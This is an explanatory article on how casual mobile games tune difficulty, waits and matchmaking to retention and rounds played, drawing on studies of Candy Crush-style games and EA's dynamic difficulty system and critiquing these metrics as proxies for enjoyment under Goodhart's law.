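# Difficulty and Retention Tuning in Casual Games as a Case of Optimizing the Wrong Target

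## Casual games, retention metrics and proxy targets

Casual games are video games with simple rules that people play in short sessions, mostly on phones. Most are free-to-play, meaning they cost nothing to start and earn money from optional purchases and advertising. Studios keep changing these games for years after release. They make a level easier, lengthen a wait or alter the odds of a random reward, then measure whether more players came back, played longer or spent more. They tend to keep changes that raise these numbers, which may not make the game better for players. The same concern applies to AI assistants, since a company can tune an assistant to users' ratings and return visits in much the same way.

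The best-known casual game is Candy Crush Saga, which the company King released in 2012. *Candy Crush Saga has passed $15bn in lifetime IAP revenue* (Mobilegamer.biz, 2026) cites Sensor Tower estimates that players have spent more than $15 billion on the game's in-app purchases (IAP) through Apple's and Google's app stores. The game took in about $1.6 billion in each of the last two full years, and about 120 million people still play it each month.

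### How a match-three game works

Candy Crush Saga is a match-three game. The player brings together three or more pieces of one colour on a grid, usually by swapping two neighbours. The matched pieces vanish and new ones replace them. Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025) describe one such game in detail in *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*. They do not name it, but they liken it to Candy Crush Saga.

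Players take the game's levels in a fixed order. Each level sets a goal, such as a score or a number of pieces of a certain colour, and limits the moves or time allowed. Players who succeed earn one to three stars and open the next level. Some levels take two or three tries, and others often take 20 or more. In the researchers' data on 79 million rounds, players won 39% of the time, and a round lasted about two minutes. Luck strongly affects the result because the game reshuffles the board for every attempt. The software also sets the probability that pieces of the same colour land side by side, so a studio can make a level easier without changing any rule the player sees.

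A player who fails a level loses a life. Players can hold at most five lives and get one back every 30 minutes. The game also has gates after level 40 and every 20 levels from there, where the player must wait five days before trying higher levels but can still play earlier ones. Playrix, the maker of the match-three game Gardenscapes, uses the same life limit and refill time.

Players can get around all of this with coins. Everyone starts with 70 and can buy more with real money, so the studio sells a way past everything that stops a player. Players can spend coins on a new life, passage through a gate (about a dollar's worth), or boosters, which make a board easier, for instance by reducing the number of colours on it.

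### Why most players never pay

Players who won't pay can wait for lives to refill or for the gate to open after five days, and they can retry a hard level, since the next shuffle may be easier. Free coins cover some of the early temptations to spend, and many players leave before using any. Ascarza and colleagues found that among people who quit within 28 days of installing the game, over 60% had not used any coins and over 99% had spent no money. Among those who kept playing after that, 64% had used a coin in the first 28 days and 4.1% had paid.

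The gap between those groups does not prove that keeping people longer makes them pay. People who like a game more will both stay longer and spend more, whatever the studio does. The later levels are also harder, which gives players more to pay for.

Players who don't pay still bring in money. The game shows them video ads of 10 to 30 seconds before a new round, so more rounds mean more advertising income. A few of these players also become paying customers.

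### Retention, churn and engagement

Retention is the share of users who come back after a set time. To compute it, a studio takes everyone who first played on a given day, a group that analysts call a cohort, and follows that cohort forward:

retention on day *t* = players in the cohort who play on day *t* ÷ all players in the cohort

Following a cohort matters because a plain count of daily users can mislead. In *Measuring Player Retention and Monetization using the Mean Cumulative Function*, Viljanen, Airola and colleagues (2017) give an example from Hipster Sheep, a puzzle game then in development. Its total sessions rose from 24 a day to 474 within six days. But the 103 people who joined on the third of those days fell from 176 sessions a day to 20 within five days, a drop hidden in the total by sessions from new arrivals.

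Players rarely announce that they have left a game, so studios infer their departure, called churn, from inactivity, and they differ over how long a player must be inactive to count. Ascarza and colleagues use 30 days without play. Roohi, Relas and colleagues (2020), who worked with the maker of Angry Birds, use seven days in *Predicting Game Difficulty and Churn Without Players*. They accept that some of those players will return, but a studio comparing two versions of a level needs a cutoff. Because cutoffs differ, churn rates from different studies may not be comparable.

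Engagement is the amount of use, in rounds, minutes or sessions. It does not measure absorption or pleasure, although the word suggests both in ordinary speech. In GameAnalytics' *2026 Mobile & PC Gaming Benchmarks* (2026), which cover 16,262 games, players of the median mobile game spend about 12 minutes a day on it, in just under four sessions.

Average revenue per user is the revenue in a given period divided by the number of users. Lifetime value is the revenue a player brings in over their whole time in the game. A studio loses money if it pays more to attract a player than that player's lifetime value.

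### One retention curve

Ascarza and colleagues drew a random sample of 10,000 users of their match-three game. Of these users, 47.5% played the day after installing the game and 9.0% played on day 28.

Most of the loss came on the day after installation, when more than half the sample did not play. From then until day 28, the number playing fell by an average of about 6% a day. The 91% counted as absent on day 28 may include people who played again later. Those who came back also played fewer rounds a day as the weeks passed.

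These numbers are excellent by industry standards. GameAnalytics reports that median retention in 2025 was just under 4% on day 7 and between 0.68% and 0.79% on day 30. Only the top 1% of games reached 13–15% on day 30. A typical mobile game loses nearly all its players within a month, which partly explains why studios watch retention so closely.

The retention curve is also directly linked to income. Viljanen and colleagues point out that adding up retention over successive days gives the expected number of days on which a player plays. One extra percentage point on each of the first 28 days would therefore add 2,800 days of play for every 10,000 people who install the game. If an active player brings in roughly the same amount each day through advertisements and occasional purchases, lifetime value rises in proportion to the area under the curve.

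### Why studios tune to these numbers

The developer of a game sold for a single price knows the income from each player at the sale. A free-to-play game collects money gradually, and its developers can rarely wait until every player has left before judging a change. Retention figures are available sooner, with day-1 retention known the day after players install the game.

Retention metrics also take almost no effort to collect, because the software logs every player's activity automatically. The log of one Hipster Sheep player shows a first session of under nine minutes, a purchase of €1.09 a little over two hours later, 29 minutes of play the next day, and a last session on day 16, with no activity for almost three months afterward. Finding out whether the player enjoyed the game would have required asking them.

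Players' early behaviour predicts later income. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *SHORE*, built a model that estimates a player's revenue over 60 days from the first seven days of behaviour. In live use, it cut prediction error by 48% relative to existing methods. *Rapid Prediction of Player Retention in Free-to-Play Mobile Games* (2016) reports that data from a single session had little predictive power, while the amount and regularity of play over a day or a week predicted retention much better. After a week, the best predictor of whether a player would stay was how long that player had already been away.

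A studio measures how a change affects these numbers by running an A/B test. It randomly assigns players to version A, the existing game, or version B, the same game with one change, and compares the groups after some days. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start in skill, patience and willingness to pay, so a later difference too large to be luck must come from the change. The company in Ascarza and colleagues' study tested easier boards this way on 330,000 players.

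The smallest effect a studio can detect depends on how many players get each version. With day-28 retention near 9% and 10,000 players in each version, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.4 percentage points, so a gain must be about 0.8 points to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 100,000 players in each version, the threshold falls to about a quarter of a point. Another reason to prefer retention is that revenue is noisier, since a few high spenders who land in one version by chance can swing its average.

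This evidence shows that retention is convenient and correlates with income, but not that it measures what players get out of a game.

### Aims, targets and Goodhart's law

The aim of a product is what it should give its user, which for a casual game is chiefly enjoyment. The target is the quantity that its makers tune the product to increase. Game logs do not record enjoyment, so a studio increases something it can count and hopes that enjoyment increases too. A measurable quantity used in place of an aim in this way is called a proxy.

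People in the field readily treat playtime and retention as measures of enjoyment. Viljanen and colleagues write that expected playtime can measure how much players enjoy a game, and that retention tells developers how players enjoy it over time. GameAnalytics is a little more careful, saying that strong retention indicates that players are finding "value, enjoyment, or a reason to return". But players can have a reason to return, such as a reward that expires at midnight, without finding value or enjoyment in the game. *Playing to Pay* (2025), a study of Korean mobile games, found daily login rewards in 95% of the games it covered.

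Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart argued that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Taken as a universal law, that is too strong. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, begin with the simplest case:

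*M* = *G* + noise

Here *G* is the goal, *M* is the measure and the noise is random error. A studio that picks the designs with the highest *M* selects partly for real quality and partly for luck, so *G* is lower than *M* suggested, but still higher than before. If *G* and the noise vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a design that scores ten points above average on *M* will, on average, be five points above average on *G*.

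El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the gap between goal and measure, meaning how often very large gaps occur. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal, and long tails make harm more likely. Their proof assumes that the goal and the gap are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both the goal and the gap have light tails, but they construct a case with a heavy-tailed gap in which over-optimization occurs.

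Suppose a studio compares a thousand game designs and picks the one with the highest retention. If retention is off by a few points as a measure of each design's enjoyment, the studio will very probably pick a good design. But if three of the designs raise retention hugely in ways unrelated to enjoyment, it will probably pick one of those three.

A proxy can fail in at least three ways, and different evidence reveals each one. One is that the proxy was never closely related to the aim. Players return to a game because they enjoy it, but also out of habit, because they are bored on a train, or because a friend asks them for a life, so a rise in retention is weak evidence of enjoyment even before anyone optimizes for it. A single survey comparing players' ratings with their logs could reveal this weak relationship.

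Even if players who enjoy a game do return more often, heavy optimization can break that relationship. A studio that notices the relationship might give players coins for returning, which would raise retention without increasing enjoyment. Manheim and Garrabrant class this as a causal failure and compare it to a teacher changing students' test scores, which does not improve their learning. They use "extremal" only for cases where optimization pushes the measure outside the range in which anyone had checked the relationship. Data from before the tuning cannot reveal either problem, because the relationship still holds in those data.

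The proxy may also hold on average but fail for a minority of players. If a change gives 95 of every 100 players one extra unit of enjoyment and takes away ten units from each of the other five, average enjoyment still rises by 0.45 units, and the change will pass a test that compares averages. Retention may even rise among the five. Manheim and Garrabrant's categories do not cover this case because they treat the goal as a single number rather than something that varies between people. This omission matters in free-to-play games because a small share of players supplies most of the revenue.

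### Enjoyment, compulsion and well-being

What is good for a player involves more than one thing. Enjoyment is how pleasant the game feels at the time. Compulsion is an urge to keep playing that has become hard to resist. Well-being is how the person's life goes as a whole, including sleep, money and whatever else they might have done instead of playing.

In ordinary play, enjoying a game, feeling driven to continue and benefiting from it don't always go together. One person enjoys a puzzle and stops easily. Another plays a fortieth round without pleasure because the level is nearly beaten. A third enjoys an evening of play and is worse off for it the next morning, or better off if the evening would otherwise have been a bad one. The studio's log records each session as a start time and a length, and each may count towards day-28 retention.

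## How a difficulty algorithm maximizes rounds played

Dynamic difficulty adjustment means changing how hard a game is for a player during play, usually without telling them. Early research on it tried to keep players from becoming bored or frustrated. In *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2017) used it to maximize the total rounds a player will probably play before leaving. They worked at the game publisher Electronic Arts (EA), which put their system into a live match-three game.

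### Flow theory and the Hamlet system

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi used "flow" to mean a state of complete and enjoyable absorption in an activity. *Peripheral-physiological and neural correlates of the flow experience while playing video games*, a research review, lists nine components of flow, including clear goals, immediate feedback and a lost sense of time. The most relevant to difficulty is a balance between the person's skill and the demands of the task. *Being enjoyably challenged is the key to an enjoyable gaming experience* summarizes Csikszentmihalyi's view that people may become bored when a task underuses their skills and anxious when it overtaxes them. Designers call the region between boredom and anxiety the flow channel. Players improve with practice, so a game must get harder to keep them in the channel. Players also differ in skill, so a level that suits one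 may bore or defeat another.

*AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games* (Hunicke and Chapman, 2004) describes Hamlet, a system designed to keep each player in the channel. Hunicke and Chapman built it on the engine of the shooting game Half-Life, where players pick up health and ammunition as they explore and use them up in fights. Hamlet detects when players are "flailing", meaning they repeatedly come close to running out of what they need to get through the next fight.

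To detect this, Hamlet records how much damage the player takes over time. The sum of many small random amounts of damage roughly follows a bell curve, so the average and spread of past damage are enough to estimate the risk ahead:

probability of a shortfall = 1 − *F*(*z*)

Here *z* is the player's current health and *F*(*z*) is the probability that the coming damage will be *z* or less. If a player has 45 points of health and the next fight deals an average of 35 points of damage, with a standard deviation of 10, the probability of a shortfall is about 16%.

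When the risk is high, Hamlet can leave a health pack nearby, strengthen the player's ammunition or make enemies less accurate. Changing enemies already on screen has an immediate effect, but the player may notice. Changes to enemies that haven't appeared yet are easier to hide, but their effect is less certain. Hunicke and Chapman also planned to give each intervention a penalty score based on how often the player has died and how often the system has already helped.

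They sketched two policies for different players. The "comfort zone" policy keeps health around 50% and leaves room for mistakes. The "discomfort zone" policy, for experienced players, makes supplies scarce and keeps health at 15 or 20% most of the time. The goal of both is to keep players engaged "for the most appropriate period of time", given their skill and experience. This implies that players can be engaged for too long as well as too short a time, but the paper gives no way to calculate the appropriate period.

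Hunicke and Chapman planned to test Hamlet with heart-rate monitors and count it a success if players survived longer while staying equally aroused. Heart rate is also a proxy for enjoyment, since irritation can raise it too. But Hamlet adjusted the game in response to predicted shortfalls rather than heart rate, so the heart-rate data would have been a separate check.

### Replacing flow with a count of rounds

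Xue and colleagues objected that systems of this kind rely on rules of thumb and address only the immediate problem. Making a level easier for a frustrated player may be right, but the system must also determine how much easier to make it. The researchers argued that finding the best strength for an intervention requires a quantity to maximize, and they chose the expected number of rounds a player would play over their whole time in the game.

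They preferred rounds to other measures of engagement because rounds are easy to count in their model and the measures strongly correlate. They also wanted to stop the algorithm from making the game so easy that players rush to the end. A repeated attempt at an old level therefore counts as much as a first attempt at a new one. Under this target, a level is too hard only when it loses more future rounds than it adds, rather than when it makes the player anxious, as in flow theory.

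Sepulveda, Besoain and Barriga (2020), in *Exploring Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Videogames*, list both Hamlet and the EA system as ways to keep players neither bored nor overwhelmed. The EA system can register either state only when it makes players leave. *Predicting Game Engagement and Difficulty Using AI Players* (2021) defends this kind of substitution. It calls engagement one of the most complex player experiences and measures it by churn, because any of its underlying causes can make a player quit. This is a reason to expect churn to reflect bad experiences, but rounds played and retention are still only proxies for enjoyment.

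### The model

In the model, a player's position consists of two numbers, the level *k* and the attempt *t*. After each round the player can win and move to the first attempt at level *k*+1, lose and try level *k* again, or leave for good. Xue and colleagues ignore returns to earlier levels, which they say are rare in most games.

The studio controls the win rate *w*, the probability that the player passes on this attempt. It estimates two churn rates from past players, *cW* after a win and *cL* after a loss, counting players as churned if they don't play for seven days. These rates vary by level and attempt but are the same for every player, whatever their skill or playing style.

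Let *R*(*k*, *t*) be the expected number of rounds from this attempt onward. Then:

*R*(*k*, *t*) = *w*(1 − *cW*) *R*(*k*+1, 1) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *cL*) *R*(*k*, *t*+1) + 1

The first term covers players who win and stay, who still have the next level and all later ones to play. The second covers players who lose and stay, who will try the same level again. The final 1 counts the round in progress. Players who leave contribute no further rounds.

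The value of each attempt depends on the values of later ones, so the calculation starts at the end of the game and works backward, a method called dynamic programming. Xue and colleagues set the value of having finished the last level at zero. They also stop the calculation at the 30th attempt on any level and give that attempt a value of 1. A computer then finds the best *w* for the 29th attempt at the last level, then the 28th, and so on back to the first attempt at level 1. EA does this in advance, so during play the system only looks up the answer.

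### Why the best board is the easiest or the hardest

By the time the computer chooses *w* for an attempt, it already has both future values. *R* is therefore a linear function of *w*, as Xue and colleagues note, and its graph is a straight line with this slope:

(1 − *cW*) *R*(*k*+1, 1) − (1 − *cL*) *R*(*k*, *t*+1)

A straight line is highest at one end of its range, so a board of medium difficulty can never beat both the easiest and the hardest boards allowed. The easiest is best if the slope is positive, and the hardest is best if it is negative. This conclusion and the worked examples that follow are deductions from the formula, not findings of the paper, and the examples use invented numbers.

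Suppose a player who stays can expect to play 40 more rounds after a win and 41 after a loss, and the available boards have win rates from 0.15 to 0.75. If 1% of players leave after a win, a win leads to an expected 0.99 × 40 = 39.6 further rounds. If 2% leave after a loss, a loss leads to 0.98 × 41 = 40.18, which is more. Counting the current round, the hardest board gives 41.09 expected rounds and the easiest gives 40.75, so the hardest board maximizes rounds played.

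If 10% of players quit after a loss, a loss is followed by an average of only 36.9 more rounds. The easiest board then gives an expected 39.93 rounds and the hardest 38.31, so the algorithm picks the easiest. It switches from the hardest board to the easiest when the share of players who quit after a loss reaches about 3.4%.

A loss can be worth more than a win because a player who loses still has the whole level to play. It adds a round without using up any of the game, at the price of one more chance that the player gives up. How that trade works out depends on how much of the game is left. If the churn rates never change and the limit on attempts is ignored, the hardest board is best whenever:

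*R*(*k*+1, 1) < (1 − *cL*) ÷ [(1 − *cW*) × *cL*]

With a 1% churn rate after wins and 2% after losses, the right-hand side is about 50 rounds. In a 200-level game with those rates, the hardest boards would be best on roughly the last 20 levels and the easiest on all the others. Far from the end, a player who stays can expect to play nearly as many more rounds after a win as after a loss, so the best difficulty depends on which result makes more players quit. If more quit after losses, maximizing rounds means choosing easy boards for most of the game, as a designer worried about frustration would.

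The two purposes conflict completely on the last level, where finishing is worth zero. The slope there is −(1 − *cL*) *R*(*k*, *t*+1), which is negative unless every player who loses quits, so the hardest board is always best. With a 2% churn rate after losses, it gives about six rounds on the last level, against 1.3 with the easiest. Even if half of all losing players left, it would give 1.7 rounds against 1.1. Someone who has played through the whole game would get the boards least likely to let them finish it. Few players get that far, and a studio could change the result by giving completion a positive value.

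The limit of 30 attempts, however, favors easier boards near the end. The 30th attempt has a value of only 1, so a loss just before it greatly reduces the number of rounds a player can be expected to play. In the example with 40 rounds ahead and a constant 2% churn rate after losses, the hardest board is best through the 25th attempt and the easiest from the 26th to the 29th. Only about 1% of players would still be trying by then. In a real game, the switch to easier boards would probably come sooner, because players are likely to grow more frustrated as their losses add up.

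### The hidden lever

To apply these win rates, EA needed a way to make a level easier or harder without changing its goal. In its match-three game, a number from 0 to 99 determines each round's starting board, including how close together pieces of the same colour lie. On one level that Xue and colleagues show, players won 75% of rounds on the easiest board and 15% on the hardest. A player would need an average of 1.3 attempts to win on the easiest board and 6.7 on the hardest.

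When a player starts a round, the game sends a request to EA's server, which looks up the best win rate for that level and attempt. The server finds the five boards that fit that rate most closely and picks one at random, so that the player doesn't keep getting the same board. The system therefore moves between groups of easy and hard boards rather than always using the single easiest or hardest one.

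Xue and colleagues required that players be unable to see the adjustment. If the game lowered a level's goal after a loss, players would notice on the next attempt, and winning would feel like less of an accomplishment. They did not want players to feel "coddled or abused". Hiding the adjustment is partly for the player's benefit, since it protects the pleasure of winning, but it also makes a deliberately hard board look like bad luck. The churn rates in the formula come from people who had no reason to think the studio was choosing their boards. Players who knew might leave more often after a loss, which would make hard boards worth less to the studio.

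Hiding difficulty adjustments from players predates engagement targets. Hunicke and Chapman wanted Hamlet to act "as seamlessly as possible", and Sepulveda and colleagues say any good system must go unnoticed.

### The live test

The game had more than 200 levels, and EA began the A/B test two weeks after its worldwide release. The control group got random boards, as in the ordinary game, and the treatment group got boards chosen by the algorithm. Xue and colleagues ran the test in three phases, giving the algorithm a larger share of players each time. The first two phases lasted about a month each, and the third had run for about four months when they published.

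| Phase | Share of players in treatment group | Rounds, iOS | Rounds, Android | Minutes, iOS | Minutes, Android |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | +4.4% | +4.5% | +4.4% | +4.8% |
| 2 | 40% | +7.0% | +7.9% | +7.9% | +9.0% |
| 3 | 70% | +7.2% | +6.3% | +8.0% | +7.3% |

The gains in rounds were statistically significant in every phase. Xue and colleagues also checked minutes played, in case players were fitting more rounds into the same amount of time. In the second phase, a round lasted about 3.4 minutes in both groups, so the extra rounds added playing time.

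The paper attributes the weaker first phase to limited data, some of it from a trial release that predated changes to parts of the game. It also says the effect shrank in the third phase because fewer players were new. That fits the Android figures, but on iOS the gains were slightly larger than before.

Revenue from purchases did not differ significantly between the groups. The authors had worried that maximizing engagement might reduce revenue. They suggest that the algorithm mostly "saves" players who were about to leave, and that such players rarely spend. Revenue is a noisy measure, however, so there may have been a difference too small to detect.

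The test shows that the algorithm increased rounds played, but not how, because the published totals combine two kinds of extra rounds. One player might get an easy board on a level that would have made them quit, then play 30 more levels. Another might get hard boards and need five attempts at a level they would otherwise have passed on the second. Both players add rounds and minutes, but the second is mostly being held up rather than seeing more of the game. The number of levels completed per player would help separate the two kinds of rounds.

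Most of the gain may have come from the first kind. The game was new and long, so most players were far from the end, and at that distance the formula favours easy boards if losing drives away more players than winning. The authors' explanation for the flat revenue also supports this. EA could have tested it more directly by giving a third group the easiest boards every time. If that group had played just as many extra rounds, the whole benefit would have come from making the game easier.

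### Does churn depend on the win rate?

The formula gives a straight line because Xue and colleagues explicitly assume that neither churn rate depends on the win rate. A harder board makes players lose more often, but in the model it does not change how likely they are to quit after a loss.

The churn rate after a loss may depend on the board's difficulty. A player who was one move from winning may want to try again at once, while a player who never came close may give up. If the churn rate after a loss is 0.04 × (1 − *w*), it rises from 1% on the easiest board to 3.4% on the hardest. With the other numbers from the first example, the best win rate is then about 0.57. The best board would be between the easiest and the hardest, and an algorithm that treated churn as fixed would miss it.

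The assumption can also fail because different players lose on different boards. Those who lose on an easy board are mostly weaker players, while nearly everyone loses on a hard one. The average churn rate among losers could therefore differ between boards even if no individual's reaction to losing depended on the board.

Roohi and colleagues compared pass rates and churn on 168 levels of Angry Birds Dream Blast, another match-three game, using records from 95,266 players. They calculated each level's pass rate by dividing 1 by the number of attempts each successful player needed, then averaging the results. The correlation between pass rate and churn was only −0.144, on a scale where −1 would mean that churn always fell as pass rates rose. When they counted only players who left without completing the level, the correlation was −0.586.

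The stronger correlation is still consistent with EA's assumption. Hard levels produce more losses, and each loss is another chance to leave, so even a fixed churn rate per loss predicts a strong correlation. If exactly 2% of players left after every loss, whatever the board, then 0.7% would leave before passing a level with a win rate of 0.75, and about 10% before passing one with a win rate of 0.15. To test the assumption, a researcher would have to compare churn after a single loss on easy and hard boards, ideally with boards assigned at random. EA's control group received random boards, so the company had the data to do this.

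In the Angry Birds data, hard levels drove away fewer players late in the game than early on. Roohi and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 2,000 simulated players who differed in skill, persistence and tendency to get bored. The less persistent players left early, and those who reached the later levels were harder to discourage. Adding this changing population to a simpler model cut its average squared error in predicting churn by almost 40%. In EA's game, too, jumps in difficulty between levels 21 and 80 coincided with steep losses of players, but few players left beyond level 80 even though the levels were very hard.

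This matters because the algorithm changes who reaches the later levels. If it keeps less persistent players from quitting early on, they will reach levels where the recorded churn rates come mainly from more persistent players. The formula will then underestimate how many of the less persistent players quit after a hard board. Xue and colleagues updated their churn rates as new data came in, which would correct some of this error, but only after the first of these players had left.

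Evidence from another EA game suggests that a player's earlier results matter as well. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) reports how many players stopped playing for seven days after each match in a game where players compete against each other. After three straight wins, 3.7% stopped, compared with 2.6–2.7% after a win that followed two losses. Earlier results mattered less after a loss, with 5.1% stopping after three straight losses and 4.9% after a loss that followed two wins.

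Churn after a win thus seems to depend on the player's recent results, which depend on earlier win rates. EA's difficulty model leaves this out, because it treats all players on their first attempt at a level alike, whether they passed the last one easily or after ten tries. If the same pattern holds in match-three games, winning might do less to keep people playing after a long run of easy boards. These figures are observational and come from a different kind of game, and players on winning streaks may differ from others in ways that affect how often they stop.

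EA's live test showed that the algorithm's boards produced more rounds than random boards did. That could happen even if the assumption were false and some other choice of boards would have produced even more rounds, so the test can't settle any of this.

### Other targets for difficulty

A studio can adjust difficulty without maximizing rounds. *DL-DDA* (2021) describes a system for an online game with millions of daily users that trains a neural network to set difficulty while holding the completion rate at a chosen level. The paper describes that constraint as important for making the game fun. The system outperformed the developers' hand-made rules. But it sets difficulty in advance, so if the setting is too high, the game stays too hard for a player who is stuck.

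Researchers still use the engagement approach. In *Engagement-Oriented Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment*, Mi and Gao (2025) built a system that tracks how long people play and changes the difficulty when that time keeps falling. The system treats a drop during one challenge as a sign that the challenge is too hard, and makes it easier. It treats a drop from one challenge to the next as a sign of boredom, and makes the game harder. One hundred people tried it in seven games of different genres. In every game, their average playing time and average score on an engagement questionnaire were higher than without adjustment. Mi and Gao at least asked players about their experience, although the questionnaire measures absorption and related states, which are not the same as enjoyment.

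### Matchmaking

When players compete with each other, difficulty depends on the opponent, whom the publisher can choose. Most systems pair players of similar skill. Chen and colleagues instead pair them to minimize the sum of their predicted churn risks, and note that a publisher could optimize for spending instead. They tested this only in simulations, which drew on 36.9 million real matches. With 200 to 500 players waiting, their method kept about 0.7% more of them per round than skill-based pairing did, but with 100 waiting it kept slightly fewer. The same churn model chose the pairs and determined who left, so the simulation could not expose errors in that model. Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022), in *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, analysed a simplified game with two skill levels, in which players leave only after a losing streak. The best policy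 maximizes the number of matches between low-skilled players who are in no danger of leaving and high-skilled players who are one loss away from leaving. The high-skilled player will probably win and therefore stay. *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026), a press release from the operations research association INFORMS, reports a 4–6% gain in engagement over skill-based pairing in an analysis of 5.4 million matches from the chess site Lichess. According to Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent No. 10,610,786*, EA received a patent in April 2020 on a matchmaking method that can take a player's predicted retention into account, but the patent does not show that EA has used the method in a game.

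## How difficulty and waiting affect return visits and spending

A hard level makes money when a stuck player buys a booster and loses money when the player gives up. Gates work similarly, since some players pay to skip the five-day wait and others quit during it. Making the game harder can therefore raise a studio's income at first, then reduce it for months.

### What hard levels and gates sell

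Ascarza and colleagues found both effects in the records of their match-three game. Across the first 100 levels, players were more likely to spend money in a round if the level was hard (correlation 0.55). Hard levels also lost a larger share of the players who reached them (correlation 0.88). Part of that loss comes from the extra attempts hard levels take, as in the Angry Birds data. The chance of quitting in any single round also rose with difficulty, with a weaker correlation of 0.39.

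Spending and departures both peaked just after levels 40 and 60, where players meet the first two gates. Many players stopped as soon as they reached a gate. Most purchase revenue came from boosters and gates rather than extra lives.

Players who had passed more new levels that day were more likely to pay at a gate. Progress may make people want to continue, or keen players may both pass more levels and pay more often. The company did not vary the gates at random, so these records can't show how many players the gates drove away.

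### Can a wait be good for players?

Lundy, Raman and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Pay to (Not) Play* that expensive skips, which are payments to end a wait early, might leave players happier than cheap ones, because players value an achievement more when it seems hard to get and a cheap skip makes it seem easy. This would explain why game designers price skips so high that few people buy them, even though they typically say they put players' happiness before revenue.

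In their model, *v*(*p*) is the value of finishing a task when a skip costs *p*, and it rises with *p*. A player buys the skip if the payoff from doing so, *v*(*p*) − *p*, is greater than the payoff from waiting, γ*v*(*p*), where γ is between 0 and 1 and is lower for more impatient players.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that finishing is worth $4 when a skip costs $1, and $8 when a skip costs $5. A fairly patient player (γ = 0.5) buys the $1 skip and gains $3, but at $5 waits instead and gains $4. A very impatient player (γ = 0.1) buys at either price and gains $3 both times, but pays the studio $5 instead of $1. At the higher price, the patient player is better off, the impatient player is no worse off, and the studio earns more from fewer sales.

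This depends on the value rising from $4 to $8. If it stayed at $4 whatever the price, a cheaper skip could only help players. Lundy and colleagues assume the rise rather than measure it. The rise is plausible in Clash of Clans, where clan members can see one another's progress and easily work out who paid. The researchers also assume that players of casual games respond to the price in the same way, although those games often hide who has paid. In a match-three game, players must beat every earlier level to reach the gate, so a five-day wait probably adds little to their sense of achievement.

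### Easier boards for players who were drifting away

The company in Ascarza and colleagues' study wanted to keep players who had passed level 20 and then become less active. It wrote software that gave them easier boards and tested it on about 330,000 people from June 11 to August 3. Each had played fewer than 20 rounds in the previous week, and half had played no more than two.

The company randomly assigned about 42% of these players to the new system and left the rest on ordinary boards. At midnight each day, the software reset each treated player's difficulty based on how many rounds they had played in the last seven days. At the mildest setting, pieces of the same colour were 20% more likely to land together, and special pieces that clear several others were 10% more common. At the strongest setting, the increases were 100% and 45%. The levels, their goals and their order stayed the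 same.

An earlier version of the study, a working paper by Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2023), lists the four settings. The published results show how much each one raised the win rate on the first day:

| Rounds played in the previous week | Increase in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 15–19 | 3.0 |
| 10–14 | 7.6 |
| 5–9 | 13.3 |
| 0–4 | 19.0 |

The rule did not depend on whether a player had been losing. Someone back from a holiday got the same easy boards as someone who had played just as little because they couldn't beat a level. Players went back to ordinary boards once they played 20 rounds in a week.

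Later settings depended on how much people had played since the test began, so the researchers used the first day to measure the direct effects of an easier board. They could still compare the two groups' totals over a longer period.

| Outcome on or after the first day | Ordinary boards | Easier boards |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 36.8% | 50.9% |
| Rounds played | 5.57 | 6.81 |
| New levels passed | 0.78 | 1.53 |
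| Played the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Played within 7 days | 64.3% | 66.8% |
| Played within 14 days | 74.3% | 76.3% |
| Rounds with a purchase, per 1,000 players | 5.7 | 6.9 |

Some of the extra rounds were almost automatic, because a player who wins keeps the life that a loss would have taken. Ascarza and colleagues therefore did another analysis limited to moments when players had lives left. At those moments, players in the ordinary group started another round within ten minutes 81.8% of the time, and easier boards raised that by 2.1 percentage points.

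Over the next 30 days, players on the new system averaged one more day of play and ten more rounds than the others. They reached level 44 rather than level 42. The researchers estimated the overall gain in engagement at about 20%.

EA's test of its rounds-played algorithm left open whether extra rounds came from progress or from repeated failure. The figures for new levels help with that question. On the first day, players on ordinary boards here passed a new level about once every seven rounds, while those on easier boards passed one about every four and a half. The players on easier boards played more and also saw more of the game.

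### Why spending rose

Players on easier boards played 22% more rounds than those on ordinary boards, while the chance of spending real money in a round hardly changed, at about 0.13%. The number of rounds with a purchase rose by 21%, so the extra play accounts for nearly all of the first-day increase. The company had expected people to spend more when the game was harder, and it was right about boosters, which players used in 2.3% of rounds on ordinary boards and 2.0% on easier ones.

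The drop in booster use is less certain than the rise in total spending. In the working paper's appendix, Ascarza and colleagues repeated the analysis with only each player's first five rounds, which almost anyone can play on a full set of lives. In those rounds, booster use rose slightly on easier boards. Later rounds include only people who kept playing, and easier boards may have affected who did. When the researchers used the whole day and adjusted for players' earlier behaviour, booster use was again lower on easier boards.

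When players were waiting at a gate, their chance of spending money to pass it in a given round rose from 0.105% to 0.124%, and their chance of spending coins rose from 0.55% to 0.63%. Ascarza and colleagues conclude that progress made players more willing to pay to continue.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks because easier boards help more people reach a gate, so the players waiting there may differ between the two groups even though the company assigned everyone at random. In the working paper, adjusting for players' earlier behaviour removes the effect on both money and coins, while looking only at the first five rounds makes the effect larger. It is therefore unclear whether a given player at a gate becomes more willing to pay.

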